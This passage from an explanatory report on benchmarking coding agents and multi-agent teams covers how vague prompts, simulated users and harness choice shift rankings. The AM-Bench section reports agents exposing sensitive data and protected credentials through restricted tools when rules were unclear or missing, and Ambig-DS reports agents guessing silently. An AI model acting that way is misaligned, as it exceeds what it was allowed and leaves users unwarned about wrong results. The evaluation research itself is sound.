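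| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system that always asks for missing information, or never does, scores about 50%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama did so for about 94% of the summaries, but also for about 93% of the full issues.

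The wording used to encourage questions changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V2 led Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 9 points with the neutral prompt and trailed it by 27 with the moderate one. An evaluator who tests only one wording may therefore decide which model ranks first without meaning to. The experiment also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that explored for longer before asking was scored as if it had not noticed the missing information.

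In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in data science. They took tasks in which an agent trains a model to make predictions, and made either the target or the scoring metric unclear. One of the 51 target tasks originally asks the agent to predict the number of bicycle rentals, which the data lists in a column called `count`. The unclear version renames that column `val_1`, adds a plausible decoy called `val_2` and asks for a prediction of "value". The 61 metric tasks keep the original data but omit how the predictions will be scored, so the agent may not know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

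Five models worked in the OpenCode harness. When they could not ask questions, they predicted the wrong target on 39–63% of the tasks with unclear targets and never mentioned the ambiguity. They also failed silently on 16–62% of the tasks with unclear metrics. Their programs ran normally and produced valid files, so a user would have had no warning.

The error rates on the target tasks are close to what guessing would produce. The correct column is `val_1` in 31 tasks and `val_2` in 20, so a system that always chose `val_1` would be wrong 39% of the time. Because the task gives no way to identify the right column, the agents' failure to flag the problem is a more useful finding than their wrong guesses.

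In another condition, agents could look through the data and ask one question of fewer than 50 words before training anything. With the answer, they recovered much of the lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask about clear tasks too, while cautious prompts led them to guess on unclear ones. No combination of model and prompt did well on both kinds of task. An evaluator who allows questions on vague prompts should therefore also allow them on specific ones and count how often each system asks needlessly.

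### Recovering a requirement without implementing it

A system can ask a good question, receive the right answer and still write a program that ignores it. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, measured both the asking and the use of the answers on 480 projects in 12 programming languages. They wrote a detailed requirements document for each existing open-source project, then cut it from an average of 6,764 tokens (short pieces of text) to a vague request averaging 276. The agent has to build the whole project and can send up to 16 queries to a simulated user. Behavioural tests grade the finished program.

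On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 running in Claude Code recovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and passed 37.2% of the test cases. Claude Opus 4.8, also in Claude Code, recovered only 69.6% of the requirements but passed 38.2% of the test cases.

The gap between recovering and implementing a requirement was clearer when Peng and colleagues changed the harness. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the results were:

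| Model | Harness | Requirements recovered | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 73.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 76.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 67.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 68.6% | 42.7% |

GPT-5.5 obtained more information in OpenHands but passed far fewer tests and fell from first place to second. Scoring only the questions would make OpenHands look better for both models, even though their programs were less correct there.

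Peng and colleagues also removed the need for questions by adding all the recoverable answers to the vague request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original requirements document, so a list of separate answers was harder to use than a coherent specification. The other two models did not do best with the document.

Giving the agent tests to run helped more. The simulated user can reveal example inputs and outputs if the agent asks for them. When Peng and colleagues put the same examples in the agent's folder as ready-made test files, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the model recovered slightly fewer requirements from the user. This suggests that an architecture with a tester that turns each answer into a test could gain more from a simulated user than one whose planner only collects the answers, though the benchmark did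 not compare the two.

### How a simulated user can favour one system

A simulated user makes tests repeatable and cheap to run, but it is another part of the benchmark that can favour one system. For example, it might volunteer too much. If a system asks what the tracker's file should look like, the simulated user might also give the rounding rule and the exit code. A system that asks one vague question then gets as much information as one that asks five precise ones.

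Some simulated users volunteer information by design. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), a planning component compares what the user has already said with the full specification and picks the one clarification that would help most. The simulated user's instructions also let it add new details compatible with its earlier messages. This design may suit a study of long conversations, but it would hide differences in how well systems ask for missing information.

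The user in *Ambig-SWE* does not volunteer information in this way, but it can name the files to change, which even the full prompt does not do. Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved 36.9% of tasks when it had obtained file names and 24.8% when it had not. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the file names may not explain the whole gap. File names would probably help a single model call most.

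A simulated user can also misread questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tries to avoid the unpredictability of a language model by using a lookup table as the simulated user. It makes each of 750 short programming problems unclear in three ways, by removing the goal, removing constraints or using vague terms, which gives 2,250 tasks. Each task has a table that pairs trigger phrases such as "sort order" with answers, and the conversation lasts at most five turns. If no phrase matches, the user says that it has no specific requirements and tells the system to follow standard practice. A system that asks a valid question that the table misses therefore gets misleading advice.

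Li and colleagues compared the table's decisions with GPT-4o's on 200 turns and found 96.5% agreement. However, the table missed 5 of the 89 questions that GPT-4o classified as valid. One cause was unusual wording, such as asking about "data hygiene" instead of missing values. All 200 turns came from two of the strongest models, so the check does not show how often the table misses other systems' questions.

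This matters for one of *ClarEval*'s largest differences. The table below shows how many of the missing constraints GPT-5 asked about in its first reply, and how many it had clarified by the end of a longer conversation, in two coding harnesses:

| Harness | Asked about in first reply | Clarified in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 58.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex | 55.7% | 74.8% |

Aider leads by 3.1 points when allowed one reply but trails by 35.2 when allowed several turns, so the number of turns determines which harness looks better at asking. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to Aider's weakness in longer conversations. But a system that behaves the same way in both tests and gets answers to its questions should clarify at least as many constraints in a whole conversation as it asks about in its first reply. The lookup table may have missed some of Aider's questions, or Aider may have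 started coding before it asked them.

A language model playing the user has similar problems. Peng and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 as the agent and changed only the model playing the user, keeping the user's records and instructions the same. The pass rate was 40.7% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the user and 27.4% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though the agent recovered more requirements from Flash-Lite (75.2% against 64.4%). The recovery rate comes from the user's own log of which records matched, so a user that matches records too readily can raise it without giving clearer answers.

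The instructions given to the user can also favour one way of working. In *ICAE-Bench*, if an agent submits a preliminary design, the user must tell it to use the reference interface. A team with an architect normally produces such a design, so it could obtain the correct function names and inputs without asking. A single agent that asks about behaviour may never learn them.

### Fixed facts, caps, charges and a full-information run

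The most useful control is to limit the user's answers to a **fixed store of facts**. *ICAE-Bench* pairs each hidden requirement with trigger phrases and a written answer, and the user never sees the source code or the hidden tests. For the tracker, the store could be the table of 15 requirements, with one answer for each. To check whether the user misread any questions, the evaluator can sample exchanges from every architecture, remove the system names and have a person judge whether each question received the right answer.

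A **cap** limits how much a system can gain by asking about everything, but its effect depends on what it counts. *Ambig-SWE* allows three messages, and Qwen 3 Coder fitted an average of six questions into them. *ICAE-Bench* allows 16 queries and answers up to three points in each. Counting messages favours systems that bundle their questions, so it is fairer to count the separate facts that the user reveals. The cap should also apply to the whole system, because a team of five agents with separate allowances can ask five times as much as a single agent.

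More questions do not always help. In Peng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.1, the pass rate was 22.9% when the model was allowed 8 queries, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The vague requests contained just over 20 gaps on average, so even 8 queries could in principle have covered them. With 24 queries, the model recovered the most requirements but also asked more questions that the user could not answer. These results come from one model on 50 projects, but they suggest that allowing unlimited questions would not turn a vague prompt into a specific one.

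A **penalty for each question** separates systems that reach the same score with different amounts of help. Edwards and Schuster's team resolved 69.4% of tasks with either model, but Kimi K2.6 asked an average of 8.71 questions per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it asked any. A penalty of half a point per question, averaged over all tasks, would lower Kimi K2.6's score by about 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 1. The right penalty depends on how much users mind being interrupted, so the evaluator should also publish the score without the penalty.

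*ClarEval* charges for delay instead. If P is the set of missing constraints, R the set that the system clarifies and t(p) the turn in which it clarifies constraint p, the score is

(1 ÷ |P|) × Σ 1 ÷ log₂(t(p) + 1), summed over R.

A constraint earns 1 if the system clarifies it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder each clarified about 64% of the missing constraints, but Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.365 and Qwen3-Coder 0.456 because Qwen2.5-Coder took more turns. If the evaluator counted an agent's actions as turns, this scoring would penalise the agent for exploring the files before asking a question. For agents, the evaluator should count only exchanges with the user.

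A **run with full information** provides an upper limit, against which the evaluator can calculate how much of the loss questions recovered:

share recovered = (score with questions − score without) ÷ (score with full information − score without)

In Edwards and Schuster's study with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 lost points (94%), and the single agent recovered 6.4 (41%). Both figures use the same baseline and upper limit, but a team may have a different limit from a single agent, so the evaluator should run each architecture both without questions and with full information. The share of lost points recovered also differs from *Ambig-SWE*'s relative scores. Edwards and Schuster's single agent recovered only 41% of the loss but reached 87% of the full-information score.

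Giving a system all the missing information shows how well it could do with complete answers, but doesn't test whether it can get them by asking. In *ClarEval*, GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the unclear tasks and 89.02% after receiving all the missing details. The 80-point difference is sometimes presented as the value of asking questions, but GPT-4o did not have to ask any. The percentages are consistent with HumanEval's 164 problems, so they probably exclude the 600 harder problems in *ClarEval*.

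The full-information prompt has to contain everything the simulated user can reveal. Otherwise a system could learn more from the user than from the supposedly complete prompt, as with the file names in *Ambig-SWE*, and a score above the "upper limit" would not measure how well the system asks questions.

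## Testing every prompt style on every architecture

To find out whether prompt style favours one architecture, an evaluator has to run every version of each task on every architecture, using the same models in each, and repeat each run. Statisticians call this a crossed design. With 40 tasks (the expense tracker and 39 similar ones), three prompt styles, three architectures, two models and three runs of each combination, the total is 40 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 2,160 runs.

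The cost makes it tempting to leave something out, but every omission leaves another explanation open:

| Left out | What the evaluator could get wrong |
|---|---|
| The same tasks in every style | The vague tasks may be harder, or may suit one system for an unrelated reason |
| A second prompt style | One system's lead may shrink or reverse when the requests change |
| The same model in every architecture | A better model looks like a better architecture |
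| A second model | One model's trouble with one harness looks like a weakness of the architecture |
| Repeated runs | Luck on borderline tasks looks like a real difference |

The architectures also need the same tools, time limits and rules about questions. Zeng and colleagues built their one-, two- and three-agent systems on the same harness, SWE-agent, because they had found that existing team frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT could not freely run shell commands. Comparing those frameworks with a well-equipped single agent would have tested the tools as much as the division of labour. An exact match is not always possible. A single model call, for example, cannot open files, so the evaluator has to either paste them into its prompt or treat the lack of access as part of the architecture, and should state which in the published results.

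### AM-Bench's set-up

Huang and colleagues used a crossed design of this kind in October 2026. They adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, an earlier benchmark that runs several models in several harnesses but does not systematically vary the information in the requests. The tasks include transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and writing a report from access logs. Each task has one complete request and six incomplete ones.

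Five models attempted every version in four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. All four harnesses reached the task's tools through the same server, and each run had a five-minute limit. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every restriction in the complete request, including any that the incomplete version left out.

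| Request | Finished | Obeyed the restrictions | Succeeded | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
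| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

The drops were widespread. Every incomplete version lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks.

The failures differed depending on which of the three kinds of information was missing or unclear. When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs broke no rule but did not finish. Unclear context led to the highest token use, probably because agents spent longer finding and comparing possible sources. Unclear constraints barely affected whether agents finished, but made them much more likely to break a rule.

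The grader may account for part of the drop in finished tasks. To count as finished, a run must include certain prescribed steps as well as the right output. In the access-log task, one run by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the checks on its output but failed partly because the agent had not listed the available tools first. The complete request for the sales report includes an instruction to do this, but the versions with unclear context omit it. If the grader requires the step for those versions too, an agent could produce a correct report and still fail for skipping a step that wasn't in the prompt.

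### What the zero measures

No run succeeded when the request left out the constraints. Agents finished 77.5% of these runs, slightly more than with complete requests, but each time they broke a restriction that the request no longer mentioned, so the result mainly reflects the missing rules.

In the meeting-scheduling task described earlier, the request invites the agent to use validation material, and the tool descriptions had also changed. In the complete version, the description of a tool called `task_get_validation_packet` warns that it exposes protected credentials and is not needed. In the version with missing constraints, the description offers "the complete validation packet for this task" without that warning, so an agent that opens the packet is following its instructions.

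When the rules were visible, agents nearly always followed them. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in Codex on 33 tasks that offered both types of restricted tool in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in 0 of 99 runs when the request was complete, 56 of 99 when its constraints were ambiguous and 98 of 99 when they were missing.

Agents asked a question in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints. A careful agent arguably should ask before opening unfamiliar internal material, but the tool descriptions in those runs no longer hinted at a risk. The version with ambiguous constraints tests caution better, because it still forbids clearly secret material while presenting the restricted tools as useful for the submission. Agents obeyed the restrictions in 46.6% of the runs with ambiguous constraints, and NullClaw's success rate was 14.2 points higher than OpenClaw's.

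The zero also distorts the interaction effect, as the near-zero scores did in the earlier invented example. Codex led OpenClaw by 11.8 points on complete requests and tied with it at zero when constraints were missing, so the formula gives an interaction effect of 11.8 points. The zeros also lower every harness's average across the six incomplete versions by a sixth, without changing their order. Codex averaged 22.2% over all six versions and would average 26.6% without the missing-constraints version.

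### Changes in harness ranking

Each cell below gives the success rate on complete requests, followed by the average over the six incomplete versions:

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.3 / 26.0 | 81.3 / 23.5 | 74.3 / 24.9 | 88.9 / 24.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.8 / 19.1 | 81.3 / 15.2 | 76.4 / 26.2 | 35.4 / 17.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.2 / 22.7 | 72.2 / 4.9 | 86.1 / 11.5 | 83.3 / 15.5 |
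| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6 / 20.6 | 83.3 / 6.9 | 84.7 / 16.2 | 84.7 / 24.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.9 / 22.6 | 81.3 / 30.6 | 59.0 / 20.6 | 53.5 / 21.2 |
| Average | 81.0 / 22.2 | 79.9 / 16.2 | 76.1 / 19.9 | 69.2 / 20.7 |

Prompt detail can change a comparison, most clearly in the row for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its four scores are within 2.1 points of one another on complete requests, but range from 6.9% in NanoBot to 24.3% in OpenClaw on incomplete ones. An evaluator who tested only complete requests would conclude that the harness hardly matters for this model.

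The best harness also depended on which part of the request was missing or ambiguous. Codex had the highest average on complete requests and on those with ambiguous context. OpenClaw led when the goal was ambiguous or missing, and NullClaw led when context was missing or constraints were ambiguous. NanoBot came second on complete requests but had the lowest average across incomplete ones.

No harness was best for every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot scored higher than any other combination, at 30.6%. The harnesses differed in several settings (NullClaw ran with its memory switched off, for example), so it is unclear from the scores which feature caused which change.

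Some of the narrowing between harnesses results from lower scores overall. Codex's lead over OpenClaw fell from 11.8 points to 1.5, an interaction effect of 10.3 points. But the incomplete requests cut the average success rate to about 26% of its original level, and if both harnesses had kept that share of their scores, Codex's lead would have fallen to about 3 points anyway. An equal proportional drop cannot explain a reversal, such as NanoBot's change from a 10.7-point lead over OpenClaw to a 4.5-point deficit.

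The model rankings changed too. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the top two models on complete requests but fell to fourth and fifth in average score on the incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last on complete requests but first on requests that were missing the goal.

### What a smaller test would have missed

The comparison of NanoBot and OpenClaw shows the danger of testing only one model. Averaged over all five models, the interaction effect is 15.2 points, with complete requests favouring NanoBot. For DeepSeek V4 Pro alone it is 48.3 points, mostly because that model did so badly in OpenClaw even with complete information. Without DeepSeek V4 Pro, the average drops to 6.9 points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash the effect is −6.2 points, so an evaluator testing only that model would have reached the opposite conclusion.

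The combination of model and harness often mattered more than either alone. For both complete and incomplete requests, about half of the variation among the 20 combinations remains after accounting for each model's average and each harness's average, according to the published measures of spread. Some of this remaining variation is chance, but an evaluator who tests five models in one harness and four harnesses with one model would miss most of it.

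Even with complete requests, the effect of the harness varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate ranged from 35.4% to 81.3% across harnesses, compared with differences of a point or two on the repository tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The tasks, harnesses and most of the models were different, so a small harness effect on one benchmark does not guarantee a small one on another.

Repeated runs matter because a system that succeeds on a request once may fail on it the next time. Codex succeeded in at least one of three runs on 36.1% of incomplete requests, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw. But it succeeded in all three on only 9.7%, compared with NullClaw's 12.1%. Which harness is better depends on whether a user can check several attempts and keep the best. Zeng and colleagues also found large differences between runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their developer and tester met 796 requirements in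 all three runs and another 526 in only one.

The choice of tasks can decide a close comparison. Codex led OpenClaw by 1.5 points on incomplete requests, but a different selection of tasks could easily have put OpenClaw ahead. Codex had higher success on 24 of the 48 tasks, OpenClaw had higher success on 19, and the two tied on 5.

Time limits can also change a ranking. When Huang and colleagues excluded runs that hit the five-minute limit, NullClaw replaced OpenClaw as the leader on ambiguous goals. A team whose agents work one after another would probably hit such a limit more often than a single agent. If vague requests also lead to more searching, a short limit could create an interaction between prompt style and architecture that has little to do with how well the team understands the requests.

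### Estimates with answered questions

Since nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues estimated how answers might have changed the results. For every run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

This changed the order of two harnesses. NullClaw trailed Codex by 2.3 points in the actual runs (19.9% to 22.2%) but led it by 6.4 points in the estimates (36.0% to 29.6%). Agents in NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs on incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. A benchmark without a user to answer questions therefore doesn't measure what may be NullClaw's main strength.

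The estimates are probably too high for systems that ask often. They assume that one question of any quality gets all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as well as if it had had that information from the start. They also ignore any rule the agent broke before asking. They don't penalise needless questions, although agents in NullClaw also asked more often when the request was complete, by an average of 6.3 points. Confirming the new ranking would require a test with a simulated user.

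How often a system asked questions depended on the model as well as the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its incomplete runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated gain from answers was larger in OpenClaw than in NullClaw.

### Teams on vague requests

All four harnesses in *AM-Bench* run a model in a loop with tools, so the benchmark does not compare a single agent with a team of specialised agents. The most relevant test for that comparison on vague requests is ProgSpec, which *RepoMAS* introduces along with a team design also called RepoMAS.

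ProgSpec has 270 tasks, divided equally among coding, mathematics and questions about documents. Under the three-level scheme described earlier, 360 of its 1,551 requirements are stated, 474 are inferable and 717 typically emerge only during the work. The coding requests are especially sparse, with one stated requirement and an average of five unstated ones each. For example, one asks for "configurable expiration for stale soft lock files" without giving the new option's name, unit or default value.

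RepoMAS is an attempt to build a team of agents for incomplete requests. It starts with a draft specification, a plan and a set of agents. When a missing requirement, a conflict or a failure turns up during the work, the team records it as an issue with supporting evidence. The team then proposes a change to the specification, plan or agents, checks the change and reruns only the affected parts.

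The score gives a weight of 1 to each stated requirement, 2 to each inferable one and 3 to each one that emerges during the work:

coverage = weight of the requirements met ÷ weight of all requirements

| Model in every system | Single model | RepoMAS | Seven other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 44.7% | 8.9–42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.6% | 73.7% | 63.9–68.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.5% | 94.1% | 89.4–94.5% |
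| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 94.5% | 89.5–94.2% |

RepoMAS beat the single model every time, but the results for the other seven teams depend on the model. They all did worse than the single model with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but at least 21 points better with Gemini 3.7 Flash. All eight teams scored within about five points of one another with Gemini, despite being quite different, so the single model's low score may be the unusual result. It may, for example, have given short or truncated answers. With GPT-5.5, there was little room for any team to improve.

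A team that met every stated requirement and nothing else would earn 360 of the 3,459 weighted points, or 10.4%. With GPT-4o-mini, the MetaGPT and LATTE teams scored 8.9% and 9.4%, so they must have missed some stated requirements, and a lack of information was not their main difficulty.

The best evidence that a team can help with unstated requirements is a breakdown of what RepoMAS and the single model achieved with GPT-4o-mini. The published shares imply roughly the following:

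| Requirements | Single model met | RepoMAS met |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 99% | 100% |
| Inferable | 55% | 59% |
| Emerging during the work | 21% | 29% |

These figures are approximate, since the published shares put RepoMAS slightly above 100% for stated requirements. RepoMAS's lead grew as the requirements became harder to see, but the single model was close to the maximum on the stated ones, so no team could have gained much there. Removing any one of four components, such as the check on proposed changes, lowered RepoMAS's score to between 30.3% and 33.4%, below that of the single model.

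The grading may also favour teams. For coding tasks, systems submitted implementation plans rather than working code, and GPT-5.5 judged which requirements each plan covered. Like other rubrics, this one can reward a team for writing more. GPT-5.5 also judged its own answers, which may have raised the scores in the bottom row of the results.

Most importantly, ProgSpec has no fully specified version of its tasks. Its results show which systems do well on sparse requests, but not whether RepoMAS's lead would shrink, grow or stay the same if the requests included every requirement.

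### Teams on detailed requests

Two studies tested teams on detailed requests only. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, used 46 web applications with 244 detailed requirements and 703 automatic tests. The request for a playable piano, for instance, specifies which sound file belongs to each key and requires the highlight on a key to disappear after 150 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues compared a single model call, a single-agent system called GPT-Engineer and four teams. The table gives the share of requirements for which every test passed:

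| Model | Single call | GPT-Engineer | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7% | 53.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 50.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 43.3% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.8% | 42.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 24.0% | 20.7% |

A team came first with only one of the six models, even though the table favours teams by taking the best of four. Teams could also cost much more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatDev cost 17.4 cents per project and GPT-Engineer cost 1.6 cents.

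The failures support the idea that a specific prompt can lose detail when one agent hands work to another. In MetaGPT, a product-manager agent repeatedly rewrote or compressed the requirements, and the programming agent often ignored the architect's file structure. MetaGPT met at most 5.4% of requirements with any model. In ChatDev, the programming agent received general guidance without the detailed requirements. Liu and colleagues found that small details, such as error messages, tended to disappear as requirements passed through several agents. Some teams reduced the problem by repeating the original request at later stages.

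Liu and colleagues did not run the same projects with vague requests. MetaGPT's poor result on ProgSpec with GPT-4o-mini suggests that its problems were not limited to detailed prompts.

How researchers set up a team can matter more than its design. On HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, MetaGPT scored 87.0% in *RepoMAS* and 50.6% in a study by Liu and colleagues, who ran it without adapting it to the benchmark. Its agents often renamed the function that HumanEval's tests call. The two papers' scores for the single model differed by only about 3 points.

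In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the developer and tester did better than the single agent in the averages reported earlier, but the ranking depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pair met 53.5% of requirements and the single agent met 43.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent met 48.5% and the pair met 45.5%. Only the poor result of the team with a designer was consistent across both models.

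Agents still struggled to understand the request when they were given detailed documents. In a sample of 1,000 requirements that the agents failed to implement, Zeng and colleagues attributed 27.9% of failures to overlooking the requirement and 22.2% to misunderstanding it. A team of agents could therefore help even when the prompt is specific, if one agent checked the finished work against the document.

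The planner and executor in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* solved 4 percentage points more of the tasks than a single agent with the same model and tools. That test also used fixed requests. In the paper's main comparison, which also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent limited to ready-made tools solved 32.9% of 729 tasks with that model, and an agent with a terminal solved 72.7%. If the planner and executor had a terminal and the single agent did not, this 40-point difference would hide any effect of planning.

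Similar averages can also hide different strengths. On ServiceNow, a platform for managing office and IT requests, the terminal agent solved 73.6% of tasks and a browser agent 72.4%. But the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. If vague requests were concentrated in one of these two groups, the gap between the agents' scores would widen.

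### Whether vague prompts favour teams

None of these studies varied both the level of detail and the number of agents:

| Study | Requests | Systems compared | Same tasks at several levels of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Complete and incomplete | Four harnesses without specialised teams | Yes |
| *RepoMAS* | Sparse | Single model and eight teams | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Detailed | Single call, single agent and four teams | No |
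| Zeng and colleagues | Detailed | One, two and three agents | No |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* | Fixed | Single agent and a planner with an executor | No |

Comparing results from different benchmarks does not fill the gap, because the answer depends on which benchmarks the evaluator picks. With GPT-4o-mini, the single model led MetaGPT by 29.4 points on the sparse ProgSpec requests and by 44.8 points on the detailed E2EDev requests, so vague requests appear to favour MetaGPT by 15.4 points. *RepoMAS* reports a tie between the two on HumanEval. If HumanEval replaces E2EDev in the comparison, vague requests appear to favour the single model by 29.4 points. Neither figure is a real interaction effect, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and grading.

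There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that vague prompts favour systems that can recover the missing information. In RESTestBench, a loop that could query a working service gained more on vague requirements than on precise ones. Edwards and Schuster found that, when both could ask questions, a team of agents recovered more of the performance lost to shortened issues than a single agent did, but they did not test the team on complete issues. The breakdown of RepoMAS's results also fits this claim. Each system had a specific way to find out what the request left out, and a single agent could use most of the same methods.

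The broader claim that vague prompts favour multi-agent designs is unproven, and some evidence goes against it. On ProgSpec's sparse requests, seven of the eight multi-agent teams did worse than a single model when all used DeepSeek V4 Flash. A fair test would compare a team with its requirements analyst, the same team without the analyst, and a single agent told to write out the requirements before starting. All three would have the same model, tools, token budget and limit on questions, and each would attempt the specific, semi-vague and vague versions of every task. If the single agent gained as much on the vague versions as the team with the analyst, the gain would be due to the extra analysis rather than the division of labour.

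## Measuring the bias and reporting the result

On a benchmark of a few dozen tasks, chance alone can produce a large interaction effect between prompt style and architecture. An evaluator has to calculate the effect's margin of error before treating it as bias, and then decide how much each prompt style should count.

### Telling an interaction from noise

The evaluator can apply the interaction formula to each task separately and average the results. In this invented example, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure:

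| Task | A, specific | B, specific | A, vague | B, vague | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense tracker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Countdown timer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe converter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Log sorter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.2, or 20 points, the same as the four average scores would give. The per-task values also show the spread. Their standard deviation is 0.84, and dividing it by the square root of the number of tasks gives a standard error of 37 points. Five tasks are far too few to distinguish a 20-point effect from zero.

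On a real benchmark, 0.6 is a reasonable first guess for the standard deviation. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, when each model attempts a question once, the variance of the difference between their scores is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. For two systems that pass about 80% of specific tasks and 20% of vague ones, that gives 0.16 for each style. If the differences for the two styles vary independently, their variances add up to 0.32, for a standard deviation of 0.57. For systems that score near 50% on both styles, the standard deviation would be 0.71.

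Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect δ at the 5% significance level, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ δ².

With a standard deviation of 0.6 and an effect of 3 points, n is about 3,100. The first two rows below use the sizes of AM-Bench and RealSWE:

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin | Effect detected 80% of the time |
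|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 8.7 points | ±17 points | 24 points |
| 381 | 3.1 points | ±6 points | 9 points |
| 3,100 | 1.1 points | ±2 points | 3 points |

Under this assumption, RealSWE's 1.5-point interaction between two models is well within the margin of error. The real margins for both benchmarks are probably narrower, because each task's value is an average over several runs.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than an ordinary comparison because the estimate combines the noise of two gaps. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, under somewhat more favourable assumptions.

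Calculating the effect task by task also removes noise from differences in task difficulty. A reader who has only four published averages, each near 50% on 381 tasks, has to combine four standard errors of 2.6 points, which gives a standard error of 5.1 points for the effect instead of about 3.

The number in the formula must be the number of independent tasks. AM-Bench has 20,160 runs but only 48 tasks, and the 85 variants that LHAW took from TheAgentCompany come from only 13 tasks. If a task suits one system, all its runs and variants will tend to favour that system. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44, while one that grouped the questions by passage gave 1.34.

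Resampling whole tasks avoids this error. The evaluator draws 48 times at random from the 48 tasks, allowing repeats and keeping all of each task's runs and wordings together, then recalculates the interaction. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates grouped errors and sample sizes.

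Whether differences between tasks count as noise depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that vague prompts favour teams is about tasks in general, so it needs the confidence interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider because it counts differences between tasks as noise.

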